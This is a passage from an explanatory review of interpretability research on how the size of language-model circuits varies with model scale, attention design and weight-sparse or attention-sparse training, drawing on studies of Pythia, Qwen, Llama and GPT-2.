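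Rarer words had higher density in all five models. Rare words are usually harder to predict, which suggests that models use more of their edges for harder predictions. Studies of depth, however, found only limited evidence that models use more layers on harder problems. Part of the effect may arise because a word's density is the highest among its tokens, and rare words often have more tokens. If each token's density were equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, one-token words would average 0.50 and three-token words 0.57.

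Density fell as the text grew longer in three of the five models and changed less in the other two. Kervadec and colleagues had expected a decrease, because the beginning of a sentence narrows down how it can end. The measure could also cause a decrease, because longer texts have many more attention edges, so a fixed number of useful edges makes up a smaller fraction of the total.

The first words after the prompt raised density in every model. Kervadec and colleagues speculate that human-written text requires denser computation than a model's own text because it is less like what the model would produce. Each generated word both lengthens the context and raises the proportion of model-written text, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of context length and authorship.

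## Variation with model size

Circuit sizes vary between models as well as between tasks. Larger models usually have many more edges, so a circuit can become a smaller percentage of the graph even if its number of edges stays the same or rises. A comparison between models therefore needs the number of edges in the circuit, the number in the whole graph, and the percentage.

### How the number of edges grows

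In a model with L layers of H attention heads, the heads in each layer have 3H inputs, because every head has a query, a key and a value. An input in a typical layer can receive the outputs of about H × L/2 earlier heads. Multiplying by the number of layers gives

edges ≈ 3H × L × (H × L/2) = 1.5 × H² × L².

For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the formula gives 31,104 edges. This is 4% below the exact count of 32,491, mainly because the formula leaves out the edges into MLP blocks. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, the formula gives 3.84 million edges, close to the 3,872,820 that Bhaskar and colleagues report.

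CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. Its circuit for true-or-false logic had 1,041 edges, or 0.027% of its graph, while the GPT-2 small circuit for the indirect-object task had about 1,100, or 3.4%. Because the tasks differ, this comparison does not show whether the number of edges in a circuit stays constant as models grow.

The formula for the number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads, not the number of parameters. Pythia is a family of openly released models of different sizes trained on the same data. Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8 heads, while Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pythia-1b has about six times as many parameters but fewer edges.

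### A copying task in five Pythia models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the sixth word. The corrupted prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with other random words.

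The table gives averages over 15 circuits per model, except for the KL divergence, which comes from the circuit used to choose ACDC's threshold τ. The number of edges kept is the percentage multiplied by the size of the graph. Makou and colleagues count one input per head instead of three, so their graphs have about a third as many edges as the formula gives.

| Model | Layers × heads | Edges in graph | Share kept | Edges kept | Threshold τ | KL divergence from full model |
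|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.0016 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.00063 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.00025 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.0016 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.00063 | 0.50 |

The share of edges kept falls 11-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of edges rises more than fivefold. The share depends much less on how common the words in the prompt are. In Pythia-1.4b, it was 3.2% for the rarest words in the main experiment and 2.5% for the most common.

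The fairest comparisons are between models with the same threshold, since a looser threshold removes more edges. Pythia-1.4b's graph has seven times as many edges as that of Pythia-160m, which has the same threshold, and its circuit has 1.6 times as many. From Pythia-70m to Pythia-1b, which also share a threshold, the graph grows 7.6-fold and the circuit more than doubles. This second pair is weaker evidence because Pythia-70m got only 30% to 67% of the answers right, depending on the words, while the other models got at least 93%. In both pairs, the KL divergence roughly doubles from the smaller model to the larger, so the larger model's circuit would need still more edges to match the full model's output as closely as the smaller model's circuit does.

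Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, but the larger model's circuit is a third smaller, probably because its threshold was one step looser on the scale the researchers tried. Moving one step changed circuit sizes by a factor of two to three, so with Pythia-410m's threshold, Pythia-1.4b's circuit would probably have had 4,500 to 6,800 edges, more than the 3,550 in Pythia-410m's.

Individual edges also became more interchangeable in larger models. Makou and colleagues repeated the search with new samples of the same kind of words. Two circuits found this way shared about 80% of their combined edges in Pythia-70m and 39% in Pythia-1.4b. Circuits found on rare words usually worked on common ones too, and vice versa, so the edges that differed did not seem to perform different computations. In a larger model, the size of one circuit is therefore a poorer guide to how many edges can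 take part in the task.

### The animacy task in four models

Punzo and colleagues measured the smallest circuit in each model that reached 85% faithfulness on a task where the model had to choose between a person and a thing. Qwen 3 4B had by far the smallest circuit as a percentage of its full graph, but the second largest in absolute size. The graph sizes in the table follow from each model's number of layers and heads, with one edge for each connected pair of nodes because the study merges query, key and value edges.

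| Model | Edges in graph | Edges kept | Share kept | Faithfulness reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11,611 | 1,342 | 11.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46,326 | 4,992 | 10.8% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 238,323 | 16,806 | 7.1% | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 689,599 | 12,017 | 1.7% | 0.86 |

The three larger models needed 4 to 13 times as many edges as GPT-2 small. Among those three, circuit size does not consistently increase with parameter count or graph size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model has the largest circuit, even though Qwen's graph is almost three times as large as Llama's.

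In this study, better performance cannot explain why the larger models had larger circuits, because all four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of the prompt pairs. Tokenisers can split the same word into different numbers of tokens, which could also confound the comparison, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the noun and verb were single tokens for every model. This reduced the set from 16,305 pairs to 9,532.

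The prompts also differed between models, because the researchers searched for each model's circuit on 500 pairs that the model had answered correctly by a clear margin. The search tried widely spaced sizes above 300 edges. Llama's circuit reached 92%, above the target, so a somewhat smaller one might have been enough.

The scoring method that Punzo and colleagues used, EAP-IG, may also work less well in larger models. On Makou and colleagues' copying task, EAP-IG circuits in models larger than Pythia-160m recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. If the ranking deteriorates in the same way on other tasks, a circuit built from the top-scoring edges will need more edges in a larger model even if the smallest possible circuit has not grown.

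### The same algorithm with different components

An earlier study of Pythia models also found larger circuits in larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. At each stage they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The correlation between model size and the circuit's average number of nodes over training was 0.6 for the gendered-pronoun task, 0.72 for both the indirect-object task and verb agreement, and 0.9 for the year-span task.

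Only the year-span correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, since Pythia has six models in this range and a correlation across six models must exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The correlations could also reflect a limit on the search, which considered only circuits of at most 5% of the edges. In the graphs of Makou and colleagues, that is 66 edges for Pythia-70m and about 4,000 for Pythia-1.4b. If the smaller models' searches often reached this limit, their circuits would look small whether or not they were good enough.

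Tigges and colleagues have stronger evidence that the algorithm stays the same. In Pythia-160m, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to steer later heads away from that name, and the last group raises the other name's logit or lowers the repeated name's. The same steps appeared in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences in the types of heads involved. The steps also persisted through training while individual heads changed. One head in Pythia-160m began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, without a lasting loss of performance. Circuit sizes stayed stable during training in some cases and fluctuated considerably in others, with no clear pattern by task or model.

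Xu (2026) reports in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that the number of heads in a circuit barely grows with model size. Circuits for particular abilities had 3 to 11 heads in models with 128 to 384 heads in total, and the induction circuit had 3 to 6 in every model tested. The largest model had 7 billion parameters but used only about 1 billion for any one token. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. However, the three largest models scored only 1% to 4.8% on the synthetic test before any heads were removed, so they had little performance to lose. The count also depends on how selectively a head must attend to the right token. In Pythia 1B, three heads passed the standard threshold and six passed a looser one. Xu did not test whether these small sets of necessary heads could reproduce the behaviour alone.

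Models with graphs of the same size can also rely on different kinds of edges. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for circuits with at least 80% faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. The tasks involved predicting gendered words, such as "she" after "The sister is nice, isn't". Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads and therefore about 1.59 million edges. In Llama's middle layers, the edges common to all the tasks mostly involved attention heads, while in OLMo's they mostly connected MLP blocks to each other. Even one per cent of a graph this large is a lot to inspect, at about 15,900 edges, or half of GPT-2 small's entire graph.

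### Shared keys and values

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than model size. In Pythia, every head computes its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed the most important heads from each model one after another until it had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

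| Model | Heads in model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within each family, the number of heads does not rise consistently with model size. The factual-recall column uses facts that all the models in a family knew. When each Pythia model was instead tested on every fact it knew, Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals rather than 93, so the choice of facts mattered more than model size. The factual-recall entry for Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain, because the paper's text gives eight removals and its table gives one.

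The gap between the families is large, but the units compared are not equivalent. Each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B serves seven heads, so removing one set disrupts all seven. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for both naming the recipient and recalling facts were in the first layer, and removing part of that layer may damage the processing of any text. Venkatesh's check, which removed a random head from a middle layer, does not rule this out. The two families also differ in training data and tokeniser, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of the attention design.

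Sharing keys and values between heads also affects how many edges a graph should have. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 queries per layer but only 4 sets of keys and values, so each layer has 36 separate attention inputs instead of 84. Counting each shared input once would remove more than half of the edges. The 1.5 × H² × L² formula therefore overstates the number of distinct connections in such models, and the same circuit can be a very different percentage of the graph under the two counts.

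When a method keeps a fixed percentage of a model's components, the number it keeps grows with the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the top-10% rule that Li and Subramani use selects 23 heads and MLP blocks in total. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, it would select about 106, regardless of how many are needed for the prompt.

### Where the measurements stop

CodeLlama-13B is the largest model for which these studies count the edges between heads and MLP blocks. Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 39.7 million edges if each head has its own inputs. A circuit with 0.1% of them would be larger than the whole graph of GPT-2 small. Searches at this scale take a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours even for models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, because ACDC tests edges one at a time.

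Other kinds of measurement cover somewhat larger models but do not give circuit sizes. Kervadec and colleagues' first study found a similar, nearly linear fall in error in all 13 of its models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Effective depth remained a roughly stable share of total depth in Qwen-2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study in which standard circuit techniques still worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, though the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. Ameisen and colleagues have traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but through a substitute network. As of October 2026, no published work appears to give the number of edges a frontier model needs for even a simple task.

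Existing comparisons also do not cover the abilities that distinguish the largest models, because comparing models of different sizes requires tasks that the smallest can do, such as copying a word or choosing between two names. Tigges and colleagues warn that tasks beyond small models may allow a wider range of algorithms, so the circuits for those tasks might grow differently with model size.

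## Training models to use fewer routes

Concentration may depend on a model's training as well as its size and task. Elimadi's adversarially trained models, for example, needed fewer edges than standard ones to reach high faithfulness. Other researchers have explicitly aimed for sparse connections, either by forcing most weights to zero during training or by retraining an existing model's attention.

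### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is not zero. A neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers in the residual stream's vector. Spreading a concept over many channels or neurons would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it. The procedure has four steps:

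1. Start with an ordinary dense model, in which almost every weight is nonzero, and update it by gradient descent.
2. After each update, keep the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
3. Lower that fraction steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target.
4. Leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons stop working altogether.

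Training also updates the weights that are at zero, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough. The researchers can widen the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, which leaves fewer connections per neuron.

### Finding circuits made of single weights

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. A node is a neuron, or one number in a head's query, key or value, or a block's read from or write to one channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes, which is a much finer unit than an edge between heads and MLP blocks, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491.

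They search for a small circuit as follows:

1. Give every node a mask parameter between −1 and 1. A positive value keeps the node, and a negative one fixes its activation at its average over the pretraining data.
2. Adjust the parameters to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node kept. A mask that switches between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
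3. Find the number of nodes that just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 for the right answer. Rescale and shift the final logits to correct the circuit's confidence.
4. Run the search 256 times for each model and task, tuning its settings along the way.

At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Part of this gap comes from counting every nonzero weight between kept nodes as an edge. If a circuit keeps ten channels and ten neurons that take input from them, a dense model connects all 100 pairs, while a sparse one might connect 15. Because the search removes nodes and cannot drop individual weak weights, a search over edges might find smaller circuits in the dense model.

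The quote task has one of the simplest circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quote. One detects any quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key and the second as a value, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges in the whole model, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

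A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The full model's failure is better evidence that the circuit reflects the model than a low task loss is, because the researchers predicted it from the circuit and the search had not optimised for it.

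Circuits for harder behaviours were less tidy. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

### What sparsity costs

For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

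The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues do not expect these models to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they rule out training a frontier model this way.

### Circuits that the model may not use

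A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested the method in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The author trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, although on one of the three tasks only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked interpretable. Four further findings suggest that the search can build a circuit that the full model does not use:

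- **A nonsense task.** The author changed a pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The real task needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names.
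- **Changed roles.** One node responded negatively to female names in the pruned model, but positively to male names in the full one.
- **Different generalisation.** In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the pronoun should match the first name, so the answer is "him". The search used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts.

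Normalisation may artificially improve a pruned circuit's performance by amplifying the contributions of its remaining nodes. Suppose the residual stream has a size of 100 in the full model and 5 after pruning, and one node adds 2 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, so the node's contribution grows from 0.02 to 0.4. Circuits needed many more nodes when the divisor was fixed at its value in the full model. Fixing the divisor improved generalisation in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

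These experiments replaced pruned nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The author chose zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits, but concedes that averages might have been more faithful, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against judging circuits by size and task loss alone, but weaker evidence against the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues published. The author criticizes only the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising.

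As of October 2026, Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had already addressed part of the objection in their paper. They report that their circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which a researcher replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs. They defend using averages instead because abnormal activations should harm performance much more often than help it. That is reasonable for a randomly chosen mask, but the search selects for the rare masks that help. They also found that removing a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, which shows that the model needs those nodes, though it may use them differently from the pruned circuit.

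### Testing weights without pruning a circuit

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by testing one MLP weight at a time on ordinary text. They set the weight to zero, collect the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies.

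Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies undoes 0.0008 of that rise, and restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.0002, the rule scores 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of the text. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights at zero | Nonzero weights that passed |
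|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | none by design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | none by design | 0.4% |

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse models had many more weights whose removal noticeably raised the loss, so more of the computation depends on individual weights. But removal had no noticeable effect for at least about 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, and the test does not measure how many weights a prediction needs.

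### Closing most attention connections after training

Draye and colleagues started from pretrained models and retrained them to move information between fewer pairs of token positions:

1. For positions i and j, use the head's query and key to compute a probability σ(q_i · k_j), where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Draw a gate that is 1 with this probability and 0 otherwise.
2. Multiply the ordinary attention weight by the gate. If a head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, it copies 0.6 of the first position's value and nothing from the others.
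3. Retrain the model to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping its next-token loss, CE, at or below a target τ.

The training objective is

(expected number of open gates) + λ (CE − τ).

The multiplier λ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below, so the pressure to close gates increases until predictions start to get worse. Another term keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's.

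| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The increases in loss lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2% and 4%. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. A head in GPT-2 small has 2,080 possible pairs of positions in a 64-token text, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five.

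The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task of copying a letter sequence, the sparse GPT-2 small needed 9 heads to reproduce 90% of the preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. Draye and colleagues rank components by their individual effects instead of training a mask, which makes the method less likely to produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. However, for each model they report whichever of zero or mean ablation gave the smaller circuits.

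The share curves for connections between features are steeper in the sparse model, reaching 90% of the score with 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. This suggests that the sparse model uses fewer heads and roughly five times fewer pairs within each one. Retraining reduced the number of open connections much more, about 450-fold, so most of the connections it closed probably contributed little in the first place. Many may have pointed to the first token, which receives much of the attention in the original's later layers but almost none from the sixth layer onward in the sparse model. Each model had its own transcoder, which could account for part of the difference between the curves.

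### What carries over to ordinary models

The sparse version of OLMo-7B predicts text almost as well as the original with very few connections. In the graph that Kervadec and colleagues use, attention makes up more than 99.9% of the edges for a 512-token input. Closed gates carry nothing, so the sparse model reproduces its own full next-token distribution with at most about 1% of the edges. *Sparse or Dense?* reports that subgraphs with 30% of the edges of the related OLMo2-7B recovered little more than that model's most likely next token. The two results come from different models, text lengths and ways of choosing edges, but they suggest that next-token prediction does not itself require dense attention.

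Retraining OLMo-7B to be sparse may have changed its computation, rather than only removing noise. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in their two GPT-2 models and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. For individual attention connections, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% between randomly matched heads. They conclude that retraining reorganises the computation, so a circuit found in the sparse model is a poor guide to how the original works.

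Removing weights does not always simplify a computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares a dense vision transformer with versions pruned of 70% and 90% of their weights. The pruned models' weights divided more cleanly into separate groups, but their circuits for recognising 100 kinds of image were no simpler.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every block. They then changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that marks lines needing a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments show that a direction found in the sparse model can control the dense one. However, Gao and colleagues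 tested only two tasks in a four-layer model and did not count the dense model's own routes.
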